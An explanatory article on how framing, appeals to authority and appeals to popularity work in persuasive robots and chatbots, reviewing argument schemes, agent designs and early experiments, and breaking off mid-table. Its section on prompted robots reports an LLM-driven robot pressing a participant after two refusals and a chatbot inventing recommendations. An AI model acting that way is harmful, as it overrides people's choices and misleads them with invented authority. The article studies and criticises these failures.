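# Framing, appeal to authority and appeal to popularity in conversations with robots and virtual agents: how they work and whether they change agreement

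## Framing, appeal to authority and appeal to popularity as forms of argument

Framing, the appeal to authority and the appeal to popularity are three ways of making a claim more persuasive. Teachers of rhetoric have discussed such devices since antiquity, and since the 1990s computer scientists have studied them in websites, talking robots and chatbots under the name persuasive technology. Framing means choosing how to word the same or very similar information in order to influence a judgment. An appeal to authority (*argumentum ad verecundiam*) supports a claim by saying that an expert, an institution or a famous person holds it. An appeal to popularity (*argumentum ad populum*) supports a claim or an action by saying that most people accept it or do it.

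A robot in a clinic's waiting room could give one piece of advice plainly, with a frame, with an authority or with a majority:

- "Please wear a mask. Masks reduce the spread of the virus."
- "Please wear a mask. Without masks, the virus spreads more."
- "Please wear a mask. The World Health Organization recommends it."
- "Please wear a mask. Most people think we should."

The plain and framed versions give the same reason from opposite sides. The other versions offer somebody's opinion as the reason and don't mention the virus. Lieto's *On the Cognitive Parsimony of Paralogical Arguments* gives similar templates for InfoRob, a virtual robot that argued for COVID-19 rules: "The majority of people think that ...", or "According to ..." followed by the name of a person or organisation.

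### Argument schemes and critical questions

An argument scheme is a common pattern of everyday argument, with typical premises and a conclusion that further facts can overturn. For example, "Birds fly, Tweety is a bird, so Tweety flies" is a sensible inference until one learns that Tweety is a penguin. The philosopher Douglas Walton spent decades cataloguing such patterns, and the catalogue he published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008 has become a standard reference. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), which uses the catalogue to teach language models to break arguments into their parts, counts sixty schemes in it.

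The scheme for expert opinion runs roughly like this:

> Premise: E is an expert in the field that claim A belongs to.
> Premise: E asserts A.
> Conclusion: A is plausibly true.

Each scheme comes with critical questions, which test whether it holds in the case at hand. Walton and Macagno (2005), in *Common Knowledge in Argumentation*, list six for expert opinion. Applied to the robot's third line, they look like this:

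| Question | What it tests | Asked about the mask advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible the source is as an expert | How much does the WHO know about infections? |
| Field | Whether the claim lies in the expert's field | Does that knowledge extend to masks? |
| Opinion | What the expert said that implies the claim | Did the WHO mean waiting rooms, or only hospital wards? |
| Trustworthiness | Whether the source is reliable | Does the WHO have a record of honest advice? |
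| Consistency | Whether other experts agree | Do national health agencies recommend the same? |
| Backup evidence | Whether the assertion rests on evidence | Which studies support the advice? |

According to Walton's *On a razor's edge* (2014), raising one of these questions suspends the argument's conclusion until the speaker answers adequately, and each good answer strengthens the argument. Walton then refines this rule using Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments. A speaker who is asked for evidence must produce some, but a listener who doubts the expert's reliability must support that doubt, or the argument stands. A visitor can therefore suspend the robot's argument by asking what the WHO's advice is based on, but not by merely saying that nobody can trust the WHO.

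The scheme for popular opinion has a noticeably weaker conclusion:

> Premise: People generally accept A.
> Premise: General acceptance counts in favour of a claim.
> Conclusion: There is a reason in favour of A.

Walton and Macagno also give a blunter form, in which everybody accepts A and therefore A is true. Lieto defines the ad populum argument in nearly the same way, with "most people" in place of "everybody". *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) adapts a set of critical questions from Walton and colleagues: whether a significant majority really holds the opinion, whether that majority has evidence or expertise, and whether bias could have misled it. Walton and Macagno's list for majorities of experts adds a useful question about whether other evidence points against the claim.

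An appeal to popularity can cite what most people do or what most people think. "Most people here wear masks" cites what people do, so it belongs to Walton's scheme for popular practice. The premise of that scheme concerns people familiar with what is acceptable, and its conclusion is only that the practice is acceptable. A waiting room full of masked patients may show that the clinic has a rule, but it gives little information about whether masks stop a virus. A robot's script can switch between the two kinds of appeal in a single sentence, so readers of an experiment on "appeal to popularity" need to check which kind the participants heard.

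Recent research also has machines generate critical questions. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) provides about 5,000 hand-labelled questions and tests eleven language models on the task. Terms vary in related research. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), for example, uses "norms" for appeals to widely shared attitudes or behaviour, and "elite cues" for appeals to respected or high-status people, who need not have relevant expertise.

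### Framing adds no premise

None of Walton's sixty argumentation schemes is called framing, which makes sense because framing adds no premise that a critical question could challenge. "Ninety of a hundred patients survive" and "ten of a hundred patients die" state the same fact, so an argument has equivalent premises whichever wording it uses. Listeners can defend against framing only by noticing that another wording was possible and trying it.

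Psychologists commonly distinguish three kinds of framing, following a typology that Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth published in 1998.

Risky-choice framing describes a sure option and a gamble in terms of either gains or losses. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 problem, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group of participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent took the sure option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The outcomes were the same as in the first version, but 78 per cent preferred the gamble. People tend to avoid risk when outcomes are described as gains and to accept it when they are described as losses.

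Attribute framing describes one property of one thing in a favourable or an unfavourable way, with no gamble involved. For example, people rate minced beef labelled "75% lean" more highly than the same beef labelled "25% fat".

Goal framing concerns the consequences of an action and is the kind of framing most relevant to an agent that gives advice. A gain frame presents the benefit of following the advice ("with a mask, you protect the people around you"), and a loss frame presents the negative consequence of ignoring it ("without a mask, you put the people around you at risk").

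Goal framing also makes it harder to separate wording from premises. The loss frame just given states a consequence that "please wear a mask" on its own lacks, and the catalogue has schemes for arguments from positive and negative consequences. An experimenter who tests one against the other has therefore changed the wording and added a reason at the same time. To isolate framing, the experimenter has to mention the same consequence in both versions.

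One form of the appeal to popularity is the phrase "everybody knows", which is examined in *Everybody Knows that There Is Something Odd About Ad Populum Arguments* (Herman and Oswald, 2021). The phrase is odd as an argument because a fact that everybody knows should not need to be stated. Herman and Oswald suggest that it makes a claim look obvious, so the speaker seems not to need to prove it. They doubt that it persuades anyone when the exaggeration is too obvious, as when only a few insiders could know the fact. Their study uses 28 examples from websites, Twitter and online newspapers, and they offer it as a source of hypotheses for experiments. Aristotle had already noticed speech-writers using the device, and thought that it worked through shame because hearers agree to avoid appearing ignorant.

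### Fallacies or reasonable shortcuts

Logic textbooks have traditionally classified appeals to authority and to popularity as fallacies, arguments that seem sound but are not. Jansen (2020), in *The people want it*, calls this the standard view of appeals to popularity and cites Trudy Govier as a firm defender of it. Govier holds that whether many people believe something is irrelevant to whether it is rational to believe it. Other textbook authors give historical examples, such as the long-held belief that the earth was flat and the past popularity of Hitler's ideas.

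Walton disagreed. A stranger looking for the way out of a railway station does well to follow the crowd, since it probably includes locals who know where the exit is. David Godden's reply, which Jansen reports, is that this example relies on an unstated premise that these people are in a position to know, and that the argument is fallacious without it. Part of the dispute is about whether the extra premise belongs to the argument or supports it from outside. But there is also a substantive disagreement, because Walton thought that even without that premise the argument could provide a little support when a claim is uncontroversial, or when someone has to act on incomplete knowledge. Nobody in this debate thinks it provides much. A robot that says "Most people think we should", without saying which people or how they would know, is using the argument in nearly its barest form.

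By Bayes' theorem, a claim's popularity is evidence for it only if the claim is more likely to be popular if true than if false. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and would win a majority 80 per cent of the time if true and 40 per cent of the time if false. Learning that a majority accepts it then raises its probability from 50 to 67 per cent. Dedrick (2019) defends some popularity arguments using a related result, Condorcet's jury theorem. If each person answers a yes-or-no question independently and is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. When people copy one another, additional people add little evidence, and when each is right less than half the time, the majority in a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

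Ordinary readers tend to distinguish sound appeals to popularity from fallacious ones. *Metaphors and Linguistic Intimacy in Ad Populum Arguments* (Ervas, Zucca and Mosca, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Frans van Eemeren and colleagues in which people rated the reasonableness of popularity arguments from 1 to 7. Fallacious examples averaged 2.77 and sound ones 5.88. Designers therefore cannot assume that users will accept every appeal to the majority.

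Trusting authority is easier to defend, since nobody can check everything personally, but it has serious critics. *On a razor's edge* cites David Freedman, who concluded that about two-thirds of the findings in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong, and Moti Mizrahi, who argues from studies of expert accuracy that "an expert says so" gives weak support or none. Walton responds mainly by advising listeners to treat the expert's word as provisional and ask questions, rather than by rebutting this evidence. On his account, the appeal becomes fallacious when a speaker treats the expert as infallible or uses experts' prestige to make anyone who asks a question look presumptuous. A simpler and very common failure is to leave the expert unnamed, as in "experts say", because a listener then cannot get an answer to any of the six questions.

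Christoph Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, criticises the whole approach for a different reason. Lumer admires its richness but objects that Walton never developed the schemes systematically so that they lead to true beliefs, and concludes that many of them are themselves fallacious. The objection has merit, because an argument's fit with a recognised scheme shows that people commonly argue that way, but not that they should. The critical questions are the main way to judge whether they should.

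These disagreements have made the terminology inconsistent. Lieto keeps "ad verecundiam" for authorities outside their own field, with the example of Mario Draghi, the economist and former Italian prime minister, recommending a cookbook. By that definition, citing the WHO on masks is not an ad verecundiam argument, while for others it is an ordinary one. Jansen likewise follows a school that reserves "ad populum" for the fallacious version. Lander University's teaching pages classify celebrities' views on subjects they know nothing about as "snob appeal", a relative of the appeal to popularity. The English names "appeal to authority" and "appeal to popularity" cover both good and bad instances.

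### Two routes and two systems

Designers of persuasive agents often explain these effects with two theories from psychology. The first, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, describes two routes by which a message can change someone's attitude. On the central route, a person who is motivated and able to think about the message weighs its arguments. On the peripheral route, a person who lacks the motivation or the ability reacts to simple cues, such as the speaker's standing or the number of people who agree. The model predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer and resist counter-arguments better. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026), which proposes a newer model for conversational agents, still cites Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 chapter.

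Dual-process theories distinguish System 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and associative, from System 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. In the textbook example, experimenters describe a woman named Linda as independent and liberal. Many people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They accept the fast answer because the description fits a feminist.

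Lieto combines the two theories. On this view, framing and the appeals take the peripheral route and trigger System 1 processes, which escape deliberate control. A fallacy can be logically invalid and still be a useful shortcut, so Lieto does not conclude that people who respond to these arguments are irrational. Lieto proposes that an agent arguing against a false belief should open with a fast appeal, to gain time, and give the scientific reasons once the user has started to deliberate.

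Lieto offers this synthesis as an assumption. The case studies behind it compared people's choices with and without the techniques. Such comparisons cannot show what kind of thinking produced the choices. An appeal also may not belong to one route by nature. On hearing the same sentence, a distracted visitor may put on a mask just because it mentions the WHO, while another may consider whether the WHO is expert in the field, what the evidence is and what other agencies advise, and then accept the WHO's word for good reasons. To find out which process was at work, an experimenter would have to vary how much people care about the topic or how distracted they are, and see whether the effect of the appeal changes.

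### Measuring persuasion

"The robot persuaded people" can mean at least three things. Agreement is how far users say they accept a statement, usually on a rating scale, such as 1 to 7 for "Masks reduce the spread of the virus". Compliance is doing or choosing what the agent asked, whether or not the user's opinion changed. Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing users say the agent was.

A person can easily comply with a robot or find it convincing without changing their opinion. A visitor may take a mask from the dispenser to be polite, or to end the conversation, and still think masks are useless. Someone who already favoured masks may call the robot very convincing even though their view hasn't changed. People's judgement of an argument can also differ from their agreement with its conclusion. In the experiment by Ervas and colleagues, novel and negative metaphors in a popularity argument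 made readers less willing to call its conclusion logically acceptable. Familiar, positive metaphors made them feel closer to the group holding the opinion and more willing to agree.

For a claim about changed agreement, the strongest simple test asks people for a rating before and after the conversation and assigns them at random either to hear the appeal or to hear the same advice without it. The effect of the appeal is then a difference between two changes:

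> effect = (after − before, with the appeal) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose agreement rises from 4.0 to 4.8 among people who hear the appeal to the WHO, and from 4.0 to 4.6 among those who hear the plain version. The appeal added 0.2, and the other 0.6 would have occurred without it. If agreement had risen to 5.0 with the plain version, the appeal would have reduced the rise by 0.2, even though average agreement still increased among people who heard it. A study with no control group would have reported a success in both cases.

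Each part of the design rules out an explanation other than persuasion. The first rating records how much people already agreed, so researchers don't mistake existing agreement for persuasion. The control group accounts for other influences on the ratings, such as the pleasure of talking to a robot, the wish to please the experimenter, or the tendency of unusually low first ratings to rise when people are asked again. Random assignment spreads sceptics across the groups, but it does this reliably only when the groups are large. With a dozen people in each group, two or three stubborn participants can create or hide a difference.

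What a study measures also depends on its control condition. If the control group has no conversation, the comparison measures the effect of the whole encounter, including the robot. To isolate the effect of the appeal, the control group must hear the same agent make the same recommendation without it. Giving a first rating can also limit later change, because people who have just answered 3 may stay near 3 to be consistent. This affects both groups, so the comparison remains fair, but it can make an appeal look weaker than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

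## How a conversational agent selects and words an appeal

Before making an appeal, the software has to determine whether the user needs persuading and what to say. In some systems, programmers write every rule and sentence in advance. Others search a large collection of arguments for the one most likely to suit the user, and recent robots often use a language model to generate the wording. Designers know less about what a particular user will hear when the software has more control over the choice and wording of appeals.

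InfoRob, the virtual robot that argued for COVID-19 rules, is a useful example of the hand-written approach because its designers published the robot's rules and a sample dialogue.

### How InfoRob decides to argue

Augello, Città and colleagues (2021), in *A Storytelling Robot Managing Persuasive and Ethical Stances via ACT-R*, designed InfoRob to run on a physical robot. Pandemic restrictions prevented laboratory experiments, so they put an animated version on a web page, where it talked to visitors in Italian. InfoRob repeats the same cycle at every turn:

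1. The user answers a question, for example about whether they intend to wear a mask.
2. InfoRob updates a record called the information state. The record contains estimates of the user's knowledge and intention on each topic, the current and previous scenes of the conversation, and the robot's current "needs".
3. The program looks for an unmet need. A need is just a stored value with a target, and it is unmet while the value falls short of the target.
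4. The unmet need triggers a dialogue act, which is a conversational move such as greeting, asking, informing or arguing.
5. InfoRob speaks the sentence attached to that act, and the user's reply starts the cycle again.

| Situation | Unmet need | What InfoRob does |
|---|---|---|
| A new user arrives | Social affiliation | Greets the user and introduces itself |
| The user's knowledge is unknown | Competence | Asks what the user knows |
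| The user's intention is unknown | Intention assessment | Asks what the user plans to do |
| The user's intention is low | Argumentation | Argues, using a frame, an authority or a majority |
| The story needs a turning point | Climax | Asks the user to imagine being unable to follow the rule |
| The imagined problem conflicts with the rule | Open-mindedness, if switched on | Suggests an alternative |

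InfoRob gives information to users who know little about masks and a reinforcing message to those who know a fair amount. It gives an argument only to users with a low intention to wear a mask. This design loosely follows the psychological theory of planned behaviour, in which people's beliefs and attitudes shape their intentions, and their intentions shape what they do.

Once InfoRob has to argue, its last step is to pick framing, authority or popularity at random. The choice doesn't depend on its record of the user, so a user who distrusts health agencies is as likely as anyone else to hear one cited. Random choice suits an experiment, but very few users in InfoRob's trial heard each technique.

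### What ACT-R does

InfoRob runs on ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, which is a general-purpose program whose parts are modeled on a theory of the human mind. ACT-R's declarative memory stores facts as small records called chunks, such as "topic: masks; user's intention: low". Its procedural memory stores IF-THEN rules, such as "IF the user's intention is low, THEN produce an argument". Small workspaces called buffers pass information between these memories and the modules for hearing and speech.

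Augello and colleagues based the structure of their program on ACT-R, but did not try to simulate how a person would conduct the conversation. InfoRob's behaviour is therefore not evidence that people choose persuasive arguments this way.

A memory may contain several chunks that fit the current situation. ACT-R gives each one a score, called its activation, and retrieves the chunk with the highest score:

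> A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji + e

- A_i is the activation of chunk i.
- B_i is its base-level activation, which is higher if the program has used the chunk recently or often.
- j runs over the items in the current goal, such as the topic and the user's intention.
- W_j is the amount of activation that item j sends out.
- S_ji is the strength of the association between item j and chunk i.
- e is random noise.

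Suppose the current goal contains two items, "masks" and "low intention", each with a weight of 0.5. The program could retrieve an argument about masks or one about hand-washing, which it used a moment ago. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Mask argument | Hand-washing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Activation from "masks" | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
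| Activation from "low intention" | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50 |
| Total before noise | 1.45 | 1.30 |

The program selects the mask argument because it fits the topic, even though the hand-washing argument was used more recently. Noise can reverse the result. If noise lowers the mask argument's total by 0.1 and raises the other's by 0.1, the totals become 1.35 and 1.40, and the robot talks about hand-washing.

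Augello and colleagues valued this unpredictability because it keeps the conversation from following a fixed sequence. Under the equation, if a framed argument, an appeal to authority and an appeal to the majority have the same base level and the same associations, only noise determines which one InfoRob chooses, so it uses each about a third of the time. To make the robot prefer authorities for certain users, a designer would have to record something relevant about those users and associate it strongly with the authority argument.

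### The mask dialogue

In the sample dialogue, a user does not intend to wear a mask. The user's intention is still low after InfoRob has given information about masks, so an argumentation need arises and InfoRob selects framing at random. It warns that the risk of infection is 80 per cent higher without a mask than with one, and adds that "you may infect your family and friends with dramatic consequences".

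At the climax of the story, InfoRob complicates its own argument. It concedes that some people may have trouble following the rule and asks the user to imagine being allergic to the mask's material. It then asks again about the user's willingness to wear a mask, this time in the role of the allergic person.

InfoRob's next step depends on a setting that the program chose at random before the conversation began. If InfoRob is "open-minded", it suggests that someone with an allergy can reduce the risk by keeping their distance and washing their hands often. Otherwise it offers no alternative. Augello and colleagues based this setting on virtue ethics, which judges a person's character more than their individual acts. On their account, a good arguer listens to objections and takes them seriously. InfoRob imitates this in a very limited way, because it raises the objection itself and has the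 answer ready.

The warning about masks is labelled as framing, but it also persuades in other ways. It is a loss frame because it describes the bad consequences of refusing. It gives a statistic, which is a reason to wear a mask regardless of how it is worded. It is also a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat, in this case to people the user loves.

Even the statistic involves a choice of frame. If 10 in 100 people with masks catch the virus and 18 in 100 without masks do, going without a mask raises the risk by 80 per cent, while wearing one lowers it by 44 per cent. Both figures are correct, and InfoRob uses the more alarming one. InfoRob also leaves out the starting risk, so the same 80 per cent could describe an increase from 1 in 1,000 to 1.8 in 1,000.

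To test framing alone, InfoRob would need a matching gain-framed sentence, such as "With a mask, your risk of infection is 44 per cent lower, and you help to keep your family and friends safe." The techniques also differ in content. InfoRob's popularity sentence about masks cites the vast majority of the population but, unlike the framed sentence, includes no number and no warning about the user's family. If users agree more after the framed sentence than after the popularity sentence, the statistic or the fear could be the reason.

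### Choosing arguments to suit the user

A persuader who knows the audience should do better than one who chooses at random. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, built a chatbot that models each user's beliefs and concerns. A belief is how far the user accepts an argument, and they can fully accept one they don't care about. A concern is something that matters to them, such as fairness or student finances.

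The chatbot argues about the £9,000 annual fee that British universities charged. It draws on 146 hand-written arguments arranged in two graphs, where an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. One graph supports keeping the fee and the other supports abolishing it, so the chatbot can always take the side that the user opposes.

The chatbot states its position and shows a list of objections. The user ticks the ones they hold, or ticks a separate box if none applies, and never types an argument. For example, a user might tick the objection that fees leave students in debt. The chatbot can then reply with any argument that has an arrow pointing at that objection.

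To choose between replies, the program needs data on what people similar to the user think. Hadoux and colleagues had 80 people rate how much they believed each argument, and at least 40 label the concerns it relates to. Another 110 people ranked the concerns and took a short personality test. New users take the same test, and the program uses their answers to predict how they would rank the concerns.

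The program then simulates how the conversation might continue. This technique, Monte Carlo tree search, is also part of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. Before each reply the chatbot runs 1,000 simulations, guessing each time which objections the user will raise next. It scores each simulated conversation with a reward:

> reward = concern score × predicted final belief in the chatbot's position

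The concern score is high when the chatbot's arguments address what the user cares about most. Suppose the chatbot uses an argument about fairness instead of one about jobs. If a quarter of similar people rank jobs above fairness, the score for that step is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the predicted final belief is 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Because the program multiplies the two numbers, an argument that users believe but don't care about gets a low reward.

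The predicted belief in an argument changes as other arguments attack or defend it. In one example from the paper, a user believes an argument to degree 0.8, then hears an objection that they believe to degree 0.6. The predicted belief in the original argument falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. When a further argument answers the objection, it recovers to 0.71, a little below where it started.

The tailored chatbot's results were modest. Hadoux and colleagues compared 126 of its users with 119 users of a chatbot that chose its replies at random. About 52 per cent of users moved towards the tailored chatbot's position and 41 per cent moved away from it, against 49 and 37 per cent for the random chatbot. The average movement was 0.16 for the tailored chatbot and 0.14 for the random one, on a scale from −3 to 3. Only the tailored chatbot produced a statistically significant change from before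 to after, but that doesn't establish that it beat the random one, since the averages are almost the same.

Chalaguine, Hunter and colleagues got better results with a much simpler design in *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, where a chatbot tried to persuade meat eaters to eat less meat. The chatbot doesn't understand language. It asks whether the user worries more about health or about the environment and animals, then presents twelve arguments on that concern, half about the benefits of eating less meat and half about the harms of eating it. A comparison chatbot ignores the answer and divides its twelve arguments equally between the two concerns.

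Users rated on a five-step scale, from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would", how willing they were to eat less meat. Willingness rose by an average of 0.64 steps with the tailored chatbot and 0.20 with the other, with 50 people in each group. Chalaguine and colleagues also tried a more irritating version of both chatbots, which asked "Why do you eat meat then?" whenever the user agreed with an argument. Willingness then rose less, by an average of 0.44 steps with the tailored chatbot and 0.10 with the other.

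Users disagreed with about the same number of arguments whichever chatbot they talked to. They accepted statements about the other concern but did not change their plans because of them, so agreement with an argument is a poor guide to its effect on intention. Users of the tailored chatbot heard twelve arguments on their main concern and the others heard only six, so part of the tailored chatbot's advantage may come from the number of relevant arguments. The study measured stated intentions straight after the chat, not changes in diet.

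An earlier part of the same study suggests that an argument's subject matters more than its frame. When 100 meat eaters picked the counterarguments that appealed to them, they chose 47 to 55 per cent of each type that described a consequence, whether a benefit or a harm. People who mentioned only health when explaining their choices picked 71 per cent of the arguments about personal consequences and 21 per cent of the rest.

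Neither of these systems decides whether to cite an authority or a majority. A designer could add such appeals to an argument graph as ordinary arguments and use crowd ratings to learn which kinds of user believe them. InfoRob could then use those ratings to choose an appeal instead of choosing at random, but someone would still have to write every sentence.

### Putting the tactic in a prompt

A designer using a language model describes the robot's role and tactic in a system prompt instead of writing its sentences. The model receives these instructions before the conversation starts and generates each reply from them and the conversation so far. It picks words partly by chance, so the same instructions produce different sentences for different users.

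Suppose a prompt tells a waiting-room robot to recommend masks by citing a health authority. The robot might produce either of these invented replies:

- "The World Health Organization recommends masks in crowded indoor spaces."
- "Doctors advise wearing a mask here, and most of our visitors are happy to."

Both follow the instruction, but the second leaves the authority vague and adds an unrequested appeal to popularity. An experimenter who counts both as "authority" is no longer testing the appeal to authority alone.

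Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots*, found similar drift in a real robot. They connected Pepper, a child-sized humanoid, to the language model GPT-4 Turbo and had it advise 12 people on three tasks: dividing money among fictional charities, lessons among school subjects and ingredients in a meal. They prompted Pepper to argue logically for whichever option the person had given the least, and not to compromise.

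Pepper gave reasons almost every time. It told one participant to give more to a health charity "considering the urgency and global impact of health crises". It also paid compliments throughout, whether or not people followed its advice. Vonschallen and colleagues classify its references to urgency and social impact as scarcity and social proof, two of the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence. Social proof is close to the appeal to popularity, but the label seems doubtful here, because citing a charity's effect on society as a reason to support it is quite different from claiming that most people do.

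GPT-4 Turbo did not always follow its instructions. Pepper kept pressing one participant after two clear refusals. With two others it failed to argue for its position, even when they asked for its opinion. The model is several generations old, so such lapses are probably rarer now, but wording still varies.

Participants moved resources as Pepper suggested in 22 of 36 attempts. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its choices without the robot, so we can't tell how many would have done so anyway. One participant followed all three of the robot's suggestions but called it unpersuasive.

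*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, a later paper from the same research group, concludes that designers can guide an agent of this kind only indirectly, by controlling the information it has about itself, the user and the situation. *Never say never* (2026) takes the same approach to conversations that encourage people to attend physiotherapy.

The later paper summarises an online experiment in which 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The chatbot was more persuasive when its prompt included details of the options or information about the user, such as age and tendency to conform. A prompt that gave it an outgoing, assertive personality had no significant effect, though the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Without details of the options, the chatbot sometimes made up its recommendations.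 This is a particular danger for appeals to authority, because a model told to cite an expert without being given a statement to cite may invent one.

Researchers can regain some control by checking transcripts to see which appeals users heard and measuring how much the wording varied. Vonschallen and colleagues suggest using a second language model to supervise the first, or a program that moves the conversation through fixed stages. A designer could also combine the approaches, using rules like InfoRob's to choose the appeal, a list of verified statements to supply its content, and a language model to fit the sentence into the conversation. Large trials of prompted tactics use the Pepper study's basic method of writing the tactic into the prompt.

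### Whether the agent may use an appeal at all

None of these selection methods checks whether persuasion is acceptable. Augello and colleagues acknowledge that InfoRob cannot recognise when its techniques are ethically acceptable, and leave the problem to future work. The open-minded setting does not solve this problem, because it operates only after InfoRob has argued and changes the advice but not the tactic. Given different sentences, the same program could frighten people into buying a useless product.

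European law leaves this judgement to the people who supply and use the system. *Article 5* of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. Significant harm must also be likely, and the Act's explanatory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions serious effects on health or finances. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the ban applies only when all the conditions are met. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that it can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. A truthful loss frame about masks would almost certainly be legal, while a robot that invented an expert to talk patients out of necessary treatment could well break the law.

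Companies also set rules for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Another earlier version, reposted on CSDN, ruled out using the models for targeted or scaled manipulation. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the result similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that developers may direct a model within boundaries OpenAI sets. Honesty requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, and supporting human agency means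 strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A developer could therefore have a robot cite the WHO's real advice on masks, but claiming a majority that doesn't exist would conflict with honesty. Pressing on after two refusals, as Pepper did, is hard to reconcile with respect for human agency.

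## Three early tests: an online bookshop, a news site and the InfoRob robot

Lieto concludes that appeals to popularity have no effect when they are delivered through technology. This conclusion is based on three Italian experiments, all co-written by Lieto, which took place in a simulated bookshop, on a university's news site and in conversations with the InfoRob robot. Only the InfoRob experiment involved dialogue. The other two showed the appeals as labels on a page and recorded what people chose or clicked, so they measured compliance rather than agreement.

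### The bookshop

In *Influencing the Others' Minds*, Lieto and Vernero (2014) first surveyed 175 shopping websites and 101 shopping apps. They counted displays of best sellers or customer ratings as appeals to popularity, and found such appeals on half of the websites and 37 per cent of the apps. Endorsements by people with no relevant expertise appeared on only 13 per cent of the websites and 3 per cent of the apps.

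They then built a shop that sold ten imaginary novels about adventures at sea. All cost €10.50 and had equally bland descriptions, so shoppers had little except the title to choose by. Students and staff from the University of Turin's computer science department came in one at a time, imagined buying themselves a novel for Christmas, and thought aloud while they browsed. Seven used a plain version of the shop, and 19 others used a version that promoted four of the books.

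| Promotion | What the page showed | Choices (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Book of the month | A large box across the top | 5 |
| Chosen for you | A box in the right-hand column, supposedly matched to the person's taste | 3 |
| Celebrity | A photo and praise from the economist Mario Draghi or the racing driver Fernando Alonso | 1 |
| Best seller | A box in the right-hand column | 0 |
| None | Six books in alphabetical order | 10 |

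Lieto and Vernero concluded that the promotions had influenced almost half of the participants, and that popularity was the exception, "totally ineffective".

Neither conclusion follows from the counts. If everyone had picked at random, the four promoted books out of ten would have been expected to attract 40 per cent of choices, or 7.6 people. They attracted 47 per cent, or nine people. Random picking would produce nine or more about one time in three.

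The best seller's zero is also unremarkable. If the label made no difference, each person had about one chance in ten of picking the book that carried it. This holds even if some titles were more attractive than others, because the experimenters put the label on a random book for each participant. The probability that all 19 people would miss it is:

> 0.9^19 ≈ 0.135

If the label had no effect, about one experiment in seven would therefore end with nobody choosing the labelled book. The result is evidence against a strong effect, because if the label had doubled a book's chances to 20 per cent, none of the 19 people would have chosen it only 1.4 per cent of the time. But if the label had raised the chances from 10 to 12 per cent, nobody would have chosen the book 9 per cent of the time, so the experiment can't distinguish a weak effect from none.

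The celebrity's book did no better than chance either. One person bought it, and random picking would predict about two. Lieto still lists the appeal to authority among the strategies that worked in the bookshop, and popularity as the one that failed. The two results differ by one person, who said that Draghi's endorsement had impressed her. Draghi and Alonso are also poor authorities on novels, so even a clear failure would have been weak evidence about citing real experts.

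Only the book of the month stands out. Five or more people would choose a given book by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time. But the test had four promotions, and the probability that at least one would do that well by chance is roughly 14 per cent.

Participants' comments while browsing are better evidence than the counts. All seven users of the plain shop gave the title as the reason for their choice. In the other shop, the nine people who took a promoted book gave the promotion as their reason, so they at least considered the labels. A couple of participants said that knowing what other people had bought was useless and that personal recommendations were far more relevant.

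Lieto and Vernero suspect that academics are unusually critical of blockbusters, or that some participants avoided the best seller in order to look independent. The second explanation is plausible because the experimenters watched them choose. A simpler explanation is that the instructions told participants the shop was a simulation, so they had no reason to believe that real customers had bought the book.

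### Headings on a news site

Gena, Grillo and colleagues (2019) ran the next experiment, reported in *When Personalization Is Not an Option*, on UnitoNews, the University of Turin's online magazine. It had thousands of participants, who read real articles with nobody watching them. A sidebar next to each article recommended three other stories. Everyone saw the same recommendations on a given day, but the site gave each reader a random heading above them and updated it after a week.

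The first evaluation ran for two months in the winter of 2018–19 and covered 16,134 user sessions. It compared a neutral heading with an appeal to general popularity and an appeal to the popularity of a story among similar readers. The researchers also tested whether a yellow box around the recommendations attracted more clicks. They reported the average number of clicks per story, not the share of readers who clicked:

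| Heading | Overall | Without yellow box | With yellow box |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You could also be interested in..." | 20.18 | 12.10 | 28.27 |
| "Most Popular news" | 20.48 | 13.15 | 27.82 |
| "Similar-to-You Users who read this news also read..." | 19.70 | 12.76 | 26.64 |

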